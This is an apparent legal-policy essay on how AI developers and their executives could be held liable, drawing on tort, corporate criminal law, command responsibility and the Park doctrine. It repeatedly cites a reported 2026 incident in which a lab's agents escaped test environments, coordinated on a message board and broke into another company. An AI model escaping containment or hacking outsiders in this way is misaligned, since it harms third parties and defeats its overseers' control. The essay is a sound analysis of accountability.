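A company can pay only what it has, so once a possible disaster is big enough to bankrupt it, a disaster ten times worse would cost it nothing more. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay the damages it owes judgment-proof. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and no AI developer could cover the damage from an engineered pandemic.

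Weil proposes collecting the money in advance, through punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add a sum for the catastrophe that did not happen. Suppose there are 1,000 such near misses for every disaster on the scale of the pandemic. A court could charge $16 billion for each near miss, and the developer would bear the full expected cost. If there are only ten, the charge for each would have to be $1.6 trillion, and the original problem would return. Weil accepts that the method fails if near misses are rare. Courts would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened, which researchers cannot yet do with any precision.

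Punitive damages also depend on someone suing. The July break-in was a very clear warning, but Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI instead of suing, so no court has had the chance to award Hugging Face punitive damages. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. An insurer would then have money at stake before anything went wrong.

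Under Friedman's alternative, "shared residual liability", the other frontier developers would pay whatever the responsible one could not, in proportion to how risky each is. If a catastrophe cost $500 billion and the responsible firm could pay $100 billion, a rival with 30 percent of the other developers' total risk would owe $120 billion. American states already use a similar system to protect the customers of failed insurers. Friedman hopes developers would then watch one another, share safety techniques and agree on common precautions, since each would be paying for the others' mistakes.

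A firm may take more risks if others share the cost. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would pay nothing until the responsible firm had run out of money. Measuring risk is a harder problem. Friedman's suggested formula uses computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly measure how big a developer is. A large, careful lab could owe more than a small, reckless one, and would save little by becoming even more careful. The safety agreements might also need an antitrust exemption, which Hawley flatly rejected at the September hearing.

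### Convicting the company

Slabe wants a new crime for AI companies because an award of damages carries no condemnation. The model is the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, which applies to large organisations under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Prosecutors must prove that someone associated with the organisation committed fraud to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves that it more likely than not had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

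The offence Slabe proposes has two elements. An AI system's conduct must have caused harm above a statutory threshold, and the defendant must have developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes use inside the lab. The prosecution need not prove that any human or machine intended the harm. The company has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe describes this as essentially a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed, and prefers it to a rule that treats an AI's conduct as the company's own, under which good safeguards would be no defence.

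If such a law had applied in July and the harm had passed the threshold, OpenAI would have had to persuade a court that its precautions were reasonable, even though it ran the tests without its monitors and restarted the tests days after an alert. The state would not have had to find one employee who knew enough to be guilty. A court could also order a convicted company to withdraw a model or build a compliance programme under supervision, which it could not do through a damages award.

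Slabe rejects strict liability here because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to carry. This reasoning is sound, and it is the personal-guilt argument applied to a company. But Slabe does not oppose personal liability. The proposal cites two Supreme Court cases that upheld convictions of individual officers, and Slabe earlier led work in Australia on workplace manslaughter offences that can send officers to prison for up to 25 years.

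### A shield for certified developers

Ball proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose to have one of these bodies certify and audit it every year, and in return nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm that users caused by misusing its models. The commission could revoke a certifier's licence for negligence, and all that certifier's clients would lose their protection at once. This gives developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

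Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not pay when a customer uses it for fraud. Ball also objects to letting randomly chosen judges and juries set the first real safety standards, and cites estimates that only about half of the money paid out in tort cases reaches the victims.

The shield does not protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose internally deployed model escapes and harms outsiders. Ball wrote in 2025 that few people would dispute a developer's liability for such an escape, so OpenAI could have been liable in July even under this scheme, which is much more lenient toward developers.

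### The executive who keeps the gains

The main objection to all these schemes is that the person who takes the risk does not pay the damages. A chief executive who rushes a model out may collect a bonus and sell shares at a higher price within the year. The lawsuit may end five years later, after he has left, and the company's shareholders at that time bear the loss. A larger fine does not fix this, because it still falls on the shareholders.

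Defenders of company liability reply that boards can dismiss executives and take back their pay, and sometimes they do. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, its board cancelled or recovered about $69 million of chief executive John Stumpf's pay. The first $41 million came a week after senators questioned him in public, which suggests that the board needed some outside pressure to act. American stock exchanges require listed companies to recover bonuses after a serious accounting error, but not after a safety failure.

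Dismissing a leader is even harder at an AI lab. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 in a dispute unrelated to any accident. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace directors who turn against him. A legislature could require boards to recover leaders' pay after a serious safety failure, but that would itself be a form of personal liability.

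## The view that leaders should answer for what they knew

After the break-ins of 2026, the most common American demand for personal liability was to penalize leaders who knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway. Supporters would keep company liability and add a penalty for the leader. The proposal largely avoids the objection that guilt is personal, since the leader would be penalized for his own choice.

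### What the advocates asked for

The fullest version of this view comes from Giorgos Tsetis (2026), in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*. Tsetis co-founded the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol and has invested in Anthropic and xAI, so his proposal would cover leaders of companies he has funded. He would punish leaders who knowingly release a system that poses serious risks, underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

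Tsetis writes that personal liability at Nutrafol made him worry about "what isn't on the list" and ensured that problems reached him early. But under American food and drug law, which covers supplements, executives can be convicted even if they knew nothing of the violation. That rule gives executives a reason to look for problems, whereas the rule Tsetis proposes for AI would mostly punish leaders who already knew about them.

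In legal terms, knowingly taking a risk is recklessness. Knowing that AI is dangerous in general can't be enough to convict a leader. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, so they would be guilty with every release. A prosecutor would have to show that the leader knew of a more specific danger, such as a test environment that agents had already escaped. American criminal codes also commonly require that the risk was unjustifiable, so the defence could argue that the benefits justified it.

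A company's own promises could be evidence that a leader gave a safety team too few resources. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI broke up the team the same month. The promise was probably not enforceable, but a jury could compare what a leader said safety work needed with what the leader gave it.

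The economist Dean Baker compares lab leaders to drunk drivers in *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* (Common Dreams, 2026), accusing them of "choosing to endanger the property and lives of others" for profit. The comparison is apt in that a drunk driver is at fault for deciding to drive, even before anything goes wrong. But drunk driving is easy to prosecute because legislatures have set a blood-alcohol limit that police can measure, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the driver knew he was unfit. There is no agreed limit of this kind for AI labs.

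Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont goes further. In October, Sanders (2026) wrote that an ordinary person who called in a fake homicide tip, fraudulently applied for 20 visas and hacked websites would face arrest, and he demanded that the government prosecute chief executives "when their products break the law". The person in his example would have acted knowingly, but Sanders does not say that a chief executive must have known. Taken literally, his rule would make chief executives criminally liable even when their own staff had deceived them.

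### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The same anger led to the Senate hearing on September 30. LaCasse reports that Hawley, who chaired it, complained that AI executives announce their product is out of control and then immediately add, "But we're not responsible for it." The five witnesses were three heads of AI safety organisations, a law professor and an executive from a cybersecurity firm. Altman had declined to come, so no senator could ask him what he had known about the July tests. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

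The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which now requires intentional access, and impose criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents. The bill distinguishes an agent's operator, who runs it, from its developer, who built it, though a lab that tests its own model is both.

Two summaries of the operator clause differ on what the operator must know. Mills (2026) writes in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) writes in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause the damage.

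Anyone who runs an agent presumably knows they are running it, so under Mills's wording prosecutors would in practice have to prove only recklessness. Under 葉's wording they would have to prove that the operator foresaw the hacking, and OpenAI could reply that it did not notice the July intrusion until days later. Mills's version seems more likely, because the senators probably adapted the current statute's offence of recklessly causing damage. That offence concerns the defendant's own recklessness, so a court would not have to decide whether software can be reckless.

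A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. "Had reason to know" is the language of negligence, so a court could convict a developer that had never recognised the danger. By contrast, Hawley's earlier bill on chatbots and minors, S. 3062, requires a developer to have been at least reckless, according to the text on Bill Sponsor.

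The difference between knowing and having reason to know hardly matters for a frontier developer, because its knowledge is easy to prove. OpenAI's agents escaped while it was measuring how well they could hack. A case against OpenAI would depend almost entirely on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

葉 reports that the bill would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general bring cases, including for attempts and conspiracies. The states' role would probably be civil, because the Justice Department normally prosecutes federal crimes itself, while Congress often lets states bring civil suits under federal statutes. Even so, California could sue over the hacking itself instead of calling it a public nuisance.

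Murphy says executives could go to jail, but neither summary mentions a clause about them. The opening of Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers only to "AI agent operators and developers". A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the chief executive was personally an operator or developer, or was an accomplice. Being an accomplice usually requires intent, even if carelessness is enough to make the company guilty. The bill would probably make it much easier to convict a lab than its chief executive.

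### Florida's accomplice theory

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed another approach in September 2026. Florida law already treats anyone who counsels, aids or abets a crime as a principal, so a court can punish them as if they had committed it. According to Forkast, the proposal would apply this rule to an AI system's words and actions and hold liable those who own, control, distribute or profit from the system.

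When the helper is human, Florida courts require proof that he intended the crime to happen. Under the proposal, as Forkast describes it, liability would depend on what the system said and did and on a person's connection to the system. A chief executive controls his company's models in an obvious sense, so he could be liable for a conversation that nobody at the company had read. "Those who profit" might even include an investor such as Tsetis. Unless Florida adds a requirement of knowledge or intent, the proposal is much closer to strict liability than to ordinary accomplice law.

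### Two executives who knew

To prove what a leader knew, prosecutors look at the warnings he received and what he did next. Stewart Parnell ran the Peanut Corporation of America, whose products caused a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009 that killed nine people and sickened more than 700. The company had sent customers certificates saying its peanut products were free of salmonella when tests had found it or nobody had tested them. When Parnell heard that the results for one shipment were not ready, he wrote back, "just ship it". Two of his managers pleaded guilty and testified against him. A jury convicted him of fraud, conspiracy and other felonies in 2014, and a year later a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison.

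Don Blankenship's case is closer to what might happen at an AI lab, because it was largely about pace and staffing. He was chief executive of Massey Energy when an explosion at its Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Inspectors had cited the mine for more than 500 violations in 2009, and Blankenship received daily reports that listed them. Prosecutors argued that he kept pressing for more coal while denying the mine the workers it needed to follow the rules. He had also recorded his own office phone calls, and the jury heard some of them.

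In December 2015 the jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of the felony charges, which concerned false statements to investors and regulators. The judge gave him the maximum sentence of a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that a jury could infer wilfulness from a long series of violations he knew about and failed to correct. Elimu Kajunju made a similar argument to Johnson about repeated escapes. OpenAI's 80 or more admitted losses of control could help convict a leader, but only if prosecutors could show that the reports had reached him.

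Parnell's sentence was 28 times as long as Blankenship's, although fewer people died in his case. Prosecutors charged neither man with killing anyone, and the sentences differed mostly because the charges did. Parnell had lied to customers, and fraud carries long sentences, while Congress had made wilful breaches of mine safety rules a misdemeanour.

In both cases the company had also broken a specific rule. Federal law forbids the sale of contaminated food and sets standards for a mine's ventilation and coal dust. No American statute sets comparable standards for how a lab must contain its agents, so a lab leader could know all about a danger without knowing of any offence. A law that punished leaders for what they knew would have to specify what they must not knowingly allow.

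### Wilful blindness, consent and neglect

American courts also treat a person as knowing something if he suspected it and made sure not to find out, which lawyers call wilful blindness. In the leading case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company copied a French firm's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

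If a lab's chief executive hears that agents are probably getting out of their test environment and tells his security chief to stop sending him reports about it, he would very likely meet both requirements. One who had no suspicions and never asked would meet neither, however careless that was.

British law has a standard clause that can make a company's leaders liable for its offences. Under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a director or manager is also guilty of a company's safety offence if it happened with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect.

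| Ground | What the prosecution must prove | Example at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The director knew the facts and agreed. | He reads that agents can escape and approves the next test. |
| Connivance | The director knew the facts and let things continue without saying anything. | He reads the same report and does not reply. |
| Neglect | The director failed in a duty to deal with something he knew of or ought to have known of. | He is responsible for containment and never asks whether it works. |

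Neglect can bring up to two years in prison. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2007 that the prosecution need only prove that the circumstances should have prompted the director to check, not that he turned a blind eye. Parliament was less strict in the Bribery Act 2010, which makes senior officers liable for their company's bribes only if they consented or connived. Congress could make Murphy's threat of jail credible without punishing carelessness by adding a consent-or-connivance clause to the bill.

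### Leaders who arrange not to be told

A leader who is liable only for what he knows is safer if bad news never reaches him. He can ask for short summaries, let the company's lawyers keep the detailed reports, and promote managers who deal with problems without telling him. He can do all this without ordering a cover-up or doing anything deliberate enough to count as wilful blindness. A more conscientious leader who reads every report would be easier to convict.

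Even without any such arrangement, it can be hard to establish what a leader knew. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI's exit documents let the company cancel departing employees' vested equity, a power it could use to pressure them into promising never to criticise it. Altman wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and that he should have. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents containing similar powers. A signature is some evidence of knowledge, but executives sign many documents without reading them closely. Nobody treated the matter as a crime, but if it had been one, a prosecutor would have had trouble proving that Altman knew, even though he had already conceded that he should have known.

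One remedy is to require by law that leaders be given the information. Under rules that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a lawyer for a listed company who finds evidence of a serious securities violation must report it to the chief legal officer or the chief executive. If the response is inadequate, the lawyer must go to the board. A similar rule could require a lab's staff to tell the chief executive within a day whenever an agent reached a network it was not supposed to access. Such a rule would have applied in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, when an OpenAI team saw agents on the internet. Anyone who received that report would have found it much harder to claim ignorance.

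Such a rule would have to be fairly narrow, because a chief executive who received fifty alerts a day would read few of them and could plausibly say he had missed the important one.

Whistleblower channels help when middle managers do not pass on a warning. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let staff who work on critical safety risks report serious dangers anonymously within the company. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though not with anyone a report accuses. A quarter is a long wait, since less than two months passed between OpenAI's first sighting of the message board and the attack on Hugging Face. But the channel creates a record of what leaders were told and when.

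At the September hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, asked Congress to make developers show third parties their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to alignment and control research, according to LaCasse. These records would help prove two of the faults on Tsetis's list, ignoring warnings and underfunding safety.

All of these remedies depend on someone keeping the channels working. If a chief executive lets them fail through inattention, he will again know nothing, and a law that holds leaders liable only for what they knew will not cover him.

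## The view that leaders should answer for failing to control subordinates

Some military officers prefer not to know what their troops are doing. International criminal law addresses this through the doctrine of superior responsibility, which makes a superior guilty if people under his effective control commit crimes and he fails to prevent or punish them. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control Japanese troops who had massacred civilians in the Philippines, though it did not find that he had ordered the killings. A similar rule for AI would make a lab leader answer for subordinates' wrongdoing that he could have stopped but did not.

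### What the superior must have known

The International Committee of the Red Cross explains that governments wrote the lessons of the post-war trials into a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The fullest version of the rule is Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. It sets one test for military commanders and another for all other superiors, who could include ministers and company directors.

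A commander is guilty if he knew that his forces were committing or about to commit crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". Prosecutors must prove that a civilian knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. "Should have known" describes negligence, while conscious disregard is much closer to recklessness. The textbook *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law* treats this difference as the core of the article's two-part design.

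American diplomats pressed for the distinction at the Rome conference. They argued that negligence was not normally enough for a criminal conviction, but that a commander could fairly be held to the stricter rule because he was in charge of an inherently lethal force. Anyone who wants to apply the military test to lab leaders would have to make a similar claim about frontier models, which since July have been easy to call dangerous but harder to call lethal.

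The United Nations tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda used an intermediate test of whether the superior "knew or had reason to know". In 2001 the appeals judges of the Yugoslav tribunal, the ICTY, explained this test in a case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia. A superior has reason to know if he has information, even quite general information, that should make him inquire further, such as a report that some of his soldiers are violent or were drinking before a mission. He need not have read the report, as long as it was available to him. But the judges found no general duty to seek information.

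| Test | Who uses it | When it would cover a chief executive whose agents keep escaping |
|---|---|---|
| Should have known | ICC, for military commanders | A competent chief executive would have found out. |
| Had reason to know | Yugoslav and Rwandan tribunals | A report of earlier escapes was available to him, even if he never opened it. |
| Knew or consciously disregarded clear information | ICC, for civilians | He learned of the escapes, or ignored information that clearly pointed to them. |

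The ICC's civilian test would therefore rarely make an inattentive leader liable. The tribunals' test would cover a leader who left warnings unread, but not one whose staff had stopped sending them. Only the military test clearly covers a leader who let the reporting system fail, and under that test he would be convicted for carelessness.

### Actual power, whatever the title

Both halves of Article 28 require effective control, which the Yugoslav tribunal defined as the material ability to prevent or punish a subordinate's crimes. Zdravko Mucić ran the Čelebići camp, where guards murdered and tortured Bosnian Serb prisoners in 1992. He argued that no document had appointed him commander, but the judges convicted him because he had a commander's powers in practice.

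Zejnil Delalić coordinated Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces in the area and later commanded a tactical group of the Bosnian army. Prosecutors said his "substantial influence" over the camp was enough to hold him responsible. The judges disagreed and acquitted him. He had signed papers releasing prisoners, but according to the evidence he did so on behalf of an investigating commission.

By this standard, a founder with no formal post would be a superior if he could halt a training run with a phone call. A large investor would not be one if he could only ask management to halt it. Formal power is not always enough. OpenAI's directors used theirs to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within days, so a defence lawyer could argue that they never effectively controlled him.

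Courts have applied similar reasoning to businessmen. In 1947 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the steel magnate Friedrich Flick and five associates. It convicted only Flick and his deputy Bernhard Weiss on the slave-labour count, according to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Slave Labor*. Weiss had sought more Russian prisoners to build railway wagons, and Flick had known of this and approved it. Flick received seven years and Weiss two and a half, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi War Crimes Trials*, though Flick's sentence also covered plunder and support for the SS. Lawyers often cite the case as a precedent for superior responsibility, but a leader who knows of a crime and approves it would be guilty on much narrower grounds.

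The trial of the Röchling steelworks' managers is more useful. A French tribunal convicted several of them for permitting the abuse of forced labourers, without finding that they had ordered it. One was the works manager, who dealt with the Gestapo about the factory's police. When the ICTY reviewed the case, it concluded that he had no formal authority over those police but had real power over the workers' conditions.

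### The tea factory and the radio station

Alfred Musema ran the Gisovu Tea Factory, a public enterprise in Rwanda, after a presidential decree appointed him in 1984. During the 1994 genocide, some of its employees joined attacks on Tutsi refugees, wearing factory uniforms and arriving in factory vehicles. *Legal Findings*, from the trial court of the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), finds that he had both legal and actual power over these employees and holds him responsible as their superior. He received a life sentence in 2000, according to the International Crimes Database's *Alfred Musema v. The Prosecutor*. But Musema had also led attacks himself, carrying a rifle, so he would have been guilty even without the doctrine of superior responsibility.

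Under the Rome Statute, civilian superiors answer for subordinates' crimes only if the crimes concern activities within the superior's "effective responsibility and control", a requirement the Rwandan tribunal did not have. Musema's lawyer could have argued under this rule that the massacres were unrelated to the tea business, and a prosecutor would have pointed to the company's trucks. The requirement would usually be easy to apply at an AI lab. A chief executive could be liable for crimes committed while testing how well agents can hack, because that is the lab's own work, but not for an engineer who defrauded his neighbours at the weekend.

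Ferdinand Nahimana is a closer parallel to a lab leader. He was a founder of RTLM, a private radio station whose journalists called for the killing of Tutsi. In the ICTR's *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor*, the appeals judges overturned his conviction for personally instigating genocide because they found no evidence that he had taken an active part in the broadcasts that instigated it after the massacres began in April 1994. They still held him responsible as a superior for his staff's incitement. The judges cut his sentence from life to 30 years (*UN Court Slashes Sentences on Media Bosses*, 2007).

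Nahimana had argued that the doctrine could not apply to a private citizen who lacked powers like those of a public authority. The judges answered that he needed only the ability to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes. They accepted that a board seat does not prove this ability by itself, but can count as evidence of it. Other evidence was that he had stepped in to end the station's broadcasts attacking United Nations peacekeepers and their commander, General Roméo Dallaire. He could presumably have stopped other broadcasts too.

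A chief executive who once halted a risky test would find it hard to claim that he could not have halted the next one. The inference is sound, but it means that his good decision to stop the first test can help convict him of failing to stop the second.

### How much a superior must do

A superior who knows of crimes by subordinates under his control must use "all necessary and reasonable measures" open to him to stop or punish the crimes, or refer them to the authorities. The leading case on this duty is that of Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led a Congolese political party and its army. In October 2002 he sent troops into the Central African Republic to help its president put down a rebellion, and over the next five months some of them murdered, raped and looted. Trial judges unanimously convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, as International Justice Monitor (2018) recounts.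 In June 2018 the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), the majority found that some of the crimes were outside the charges and that, for the rest, the trial judges had misjudged Bemba's efforts to stop them. He had set up inquiries, addressed his troops, held a court-martial and written to the UN's representative. The trial judges had largely discounted these measures because he seemed to want to protect his movement's reputation. The majority held that a concern for reputation did not make the measures less adequate. It also thought the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was for a distant commander to investigate crimes in a foreign country.

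To convict a commander for failing to act, a court must identify concrete steps that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken at the time. A list of everything he might have done is not enough. He may weigh the advantages and disadvantages of each measure and choose the least disruptive one, if he can reasonably expect it to work. If he sets up an independent inquiry, he answers for its failings only if they were serious, he knew of them, and he had the practical ability and the authority to correct them.

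The two dissenting judges wrote in a separate opinion that they would have upheld the conviction (ICC, 2018). A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* complains that the majority set the bar "quite low", given that the article requires "all" necessary measures. The complaint has force because Bemba had the power to order his men home, and eventually did.

The judgment makes visible safety work a valuable defence for a lab leader, who could point to a safety committee, outside evaluators and an internal investigation even if he had wanted them mainly for publicity. In Nahimana's case, the Rwanda tribunal's judges had no such efforts to assess. They held that because he had done nothing, the trial court did not need to specify what he should have done.

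The standard still places some demands on leaders. A leader who approved OpenAI's restart on July 7 could argue that the security team's repairs were the least disruptive measure, but he would struggle to show that he could reasonably have expected them to work, because the team had not understood what the agents' message board was.

### Guilty of the crime or of the neglect

Lawyers disagree about whether a convicted superior is guilty of the subordinate's crime or only of his own failure to supervise. On the first view, a commander whose men murder prisoners is guilty of murder. On the second, he is guilty only of failing to supervise them, which is serious because it resulted in murder. Article 28 can support either reading, since it makes a superior responsible "for crimes" by others that occur "as a result of" his failure to exercise proper control.

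Courts have not settled whether superiors are liable for their subordinates' crimes or for their own failure of duty. The trial judges in the Čelebići case called the doctrine "a species of vicarious responsibility". The appeals judges avoided that description because it could suggest liability without fault. In *Prosecution v. Habyarabatuma* (2015), the Rwanda Supreme Court held that liability rested on the superior's failure in his own duty, not on the subordinates' crimes.

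The answer matters most when the superior was only careless. The law professor Mirjan Damaška objected in 2001 that the doctrine could convict a negligent officer of the same crime as subordinates who committed it intentionally. It is odd, for example, to convict an officer of genocide for failing to read his reports, because genocide requires intent to destroy a group.

Sentences have varied widely. At the Čelebići trial, Mucić received seven years, while his deputy received 20 and a guard 15 for crimes they had committed themselves, according to the ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Čelebići Case* (2001). Other judges later raised Mucić's term to nine years. In 2006 the ICTY gave Naser Orić two years for failing to prevent guards from murdering and mistreating prisoners, but it acquitted him on appeal. Nahimana received 30 years, and Bemba originally received 18.

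Under Germany's code of international crimes, a superior who knowingly lets a subordinate commit a crime faces the same punishment as the subordinate. A superior who fails to supervise properly commits a separate, lesser offence, with a maximum of five years in prison if the failure was intentional and three if negligent.

The difference could be large at an AI lab. Suppose an employee secretly uses the company's agents to sabotage a rival, and the attack also disables a hospital and kills ten patients. The chief executive had received reports that this employee was misusing agents, but never opened the reports. He could be guilty of ten killings if the law treats him as sharing in the employee's crime. If he is instead guilty of neglect, the court would mainly consider how bad his supervision was. That seems fairer, because he would have been just as careless if nobody had died.

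### Why it might suit a lab

A prosecutor applying this doctrine would not have to prove that a leader ordered the conduct. No human told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, and a lab's worst accident may also happen without anyone ordering it. Ordinary criminal law mostly punishes acts, and it punishes omissions only where someone had a duty to act. Superior responsibility gives leaders that duty, so the prosecutor can ask who could have stopped the conduct and what that person did.

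The doctrine applies to whoever holds actual power, so a lab could not protect its real decision-maker by giving someone else the title of safety chief. A leader who had no warning of a crime must also discipline those responsible or go to the authorities once he learns of it. A lab leader would therefore have a reason to report an escape even if he had done nothing wrong before it.

Nobody appears to have set out in detail how superior responsibility would work for the heads of AI developers. The nearest discussion concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on teams of soldiers and AI systems, cites an argument that commanders must keep meaningful human control over such weapons. Scholars dispute what "meaningful human control" requires, but the paper treats command responsibility as a set of clear legal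 requirements that these teams must meet. This debate is about the officer who uses the weapon and largely leaves out the company that built it.

*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that civilian developers whose products are likely to be used in wars must address four reasonably foreseeable outcomes. It also argues that they can reduce or remove their moral responsibility by taking three linked, technically feasible actions. This resembles the duty to take reasonable measures, but it is a moral duty that falls on companies.

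*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) starts from the same difficulty as this view, that no single person at a company may intend or foresee what an agent does, but reaches the opposite conclusion. It suggests holding developers liable as a group, using an Australian idea called "systems intentionality", which means inferring a company's state of mind from the way it operates. A court could then treat a firm with a poor safety culture and no proper testing as reckless. Under superior responsibility, a court would instead look for the person who could have improved the testing.

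The public may be fairly receptive to this view. In the studies that *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) describes, people who blamed an AI system did not blame its developer any less. The paper suggests that they may see the developer as something like a supervisor, though it could not rule out that some treated the system and its developer as the same thing. These findings also do not show that people would want to jail a chief executive.

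### A doctrine made for atrocities

Governments accepted such a demanding rule because the crimes were genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and because the leaders behind them often escaped punishment. According to the Case Matrix Network, at least 16 of the ICC's 123 member states at the time had put all or many of the requirements for military commanders into their own law, and at least 50 others had related provisions. This shows wide support for punishing commanders over atrocities, but not for imprisoning an executive whose staff let an agent copy private code. A legislature could keep the rule's structure but set much lower penalties, as Germany has done for poor supervision.

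The requirement of an underlying crime is a harder obstacle. Bemba's soldiers had committed murder and rape, whereas no human at OpenAI is known to have committed a crime in July. So far as anyone has shown, some employees were at worst careless. Human Rights Watch raised the same problem with autonomous weapons in 2015, arguing that a machine cannot commit a crime for which its commander could be held responsible. Even if a court treated AI agents as subordinates, it would still have to decide whether what they did was a crime. Under Article 28 as written, Altman would not be liable, however much he knew.

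Congress could replace "crimes" with "serious harm", but that would change the doctrine a great deal, because a chief executive could become a criminal for failing to prevent something that was lawful when a subordinate did it. A soldier who murders a prisoner has plainly done something his commander should have stopped, whereas an engineer who leaves a gap in a test environment may have made a reasonable mistake.

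Control is also spread more widely in a large company than in a prison camp. On July 7 the on-call staff, the head of security, the research leaders and the chief executive could perhaps all have kept the tests from restarting. The tribunals accept that a superior may exercise control indirectly, through several layers, so all but the most junior of them might count as superiors. Each could say that somebody closer to the tests should have acted. This would not stop a prosecution, but a court would have to work out who could really have halted the run.

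The chief executive usually has the most complete control, but also the most remote. He can stop any test with one message, unlike Bemba, who had to work with foreign authorities, but he mostly affects containment through budgets, deadlines and appointments. Since Article 28 covers only crimes that happen "as a result of" poor control, a prosecutor might have to prove that a slower schedule or a larger security team would have prevented the escape. In Bemba's appeal, the judges asked the parties whether such proof was necessary and how strong the link had to be, then decided the case without answering. Prosecutors have to prove much less under American food and drug law.

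## The view that holding the authority is enough

A company's president can be convicted under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if the company broke the act and the president had the authority to prevent or correct the violation but failed to. The prosecutor does not have to show that a subordinate committed a crime or that the president ignored a warning. American lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine, or the *Park* doctrine after its best-known case. Applied to AI, it would make lab leaders liable for violations they had the authority to prevent, even if they did not know about them.

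### A drug repackager and a supermarket chain

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. The judge fined him $500 a count and put him on probation for 60 days. An appeals court threw out the conviction because it read the law as applying only to the company, unless the company was a front for its president.

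In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people, so Congress could hardly have meant to exempt them all. He wrote that the act put the burden on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". In his view, Congress had preferred to place any hardship on the sellers, who could at least find out what they were shipping, rather than on customers, who had no way to check the drugs.

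Justice Frank Murphy, writing for the dissenters, objected that "guilt is personal", a phrase the court used again in *Scales* 18 years later. He thought Congress could punish officers for acts they took no part in only if it said so clearly, and he thought it had not. The majority declined to say which employees stand in a "responsible relation" to a violation. Frankfurter called any attempt at a definition "too treacherous" and left the matter to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries.

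The court returned to the question three decades later. John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse, where they found mouse pellets along the walls and a hole gnawed in a bale of Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. When the inspectors returned that March, the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents were still getting at the food.

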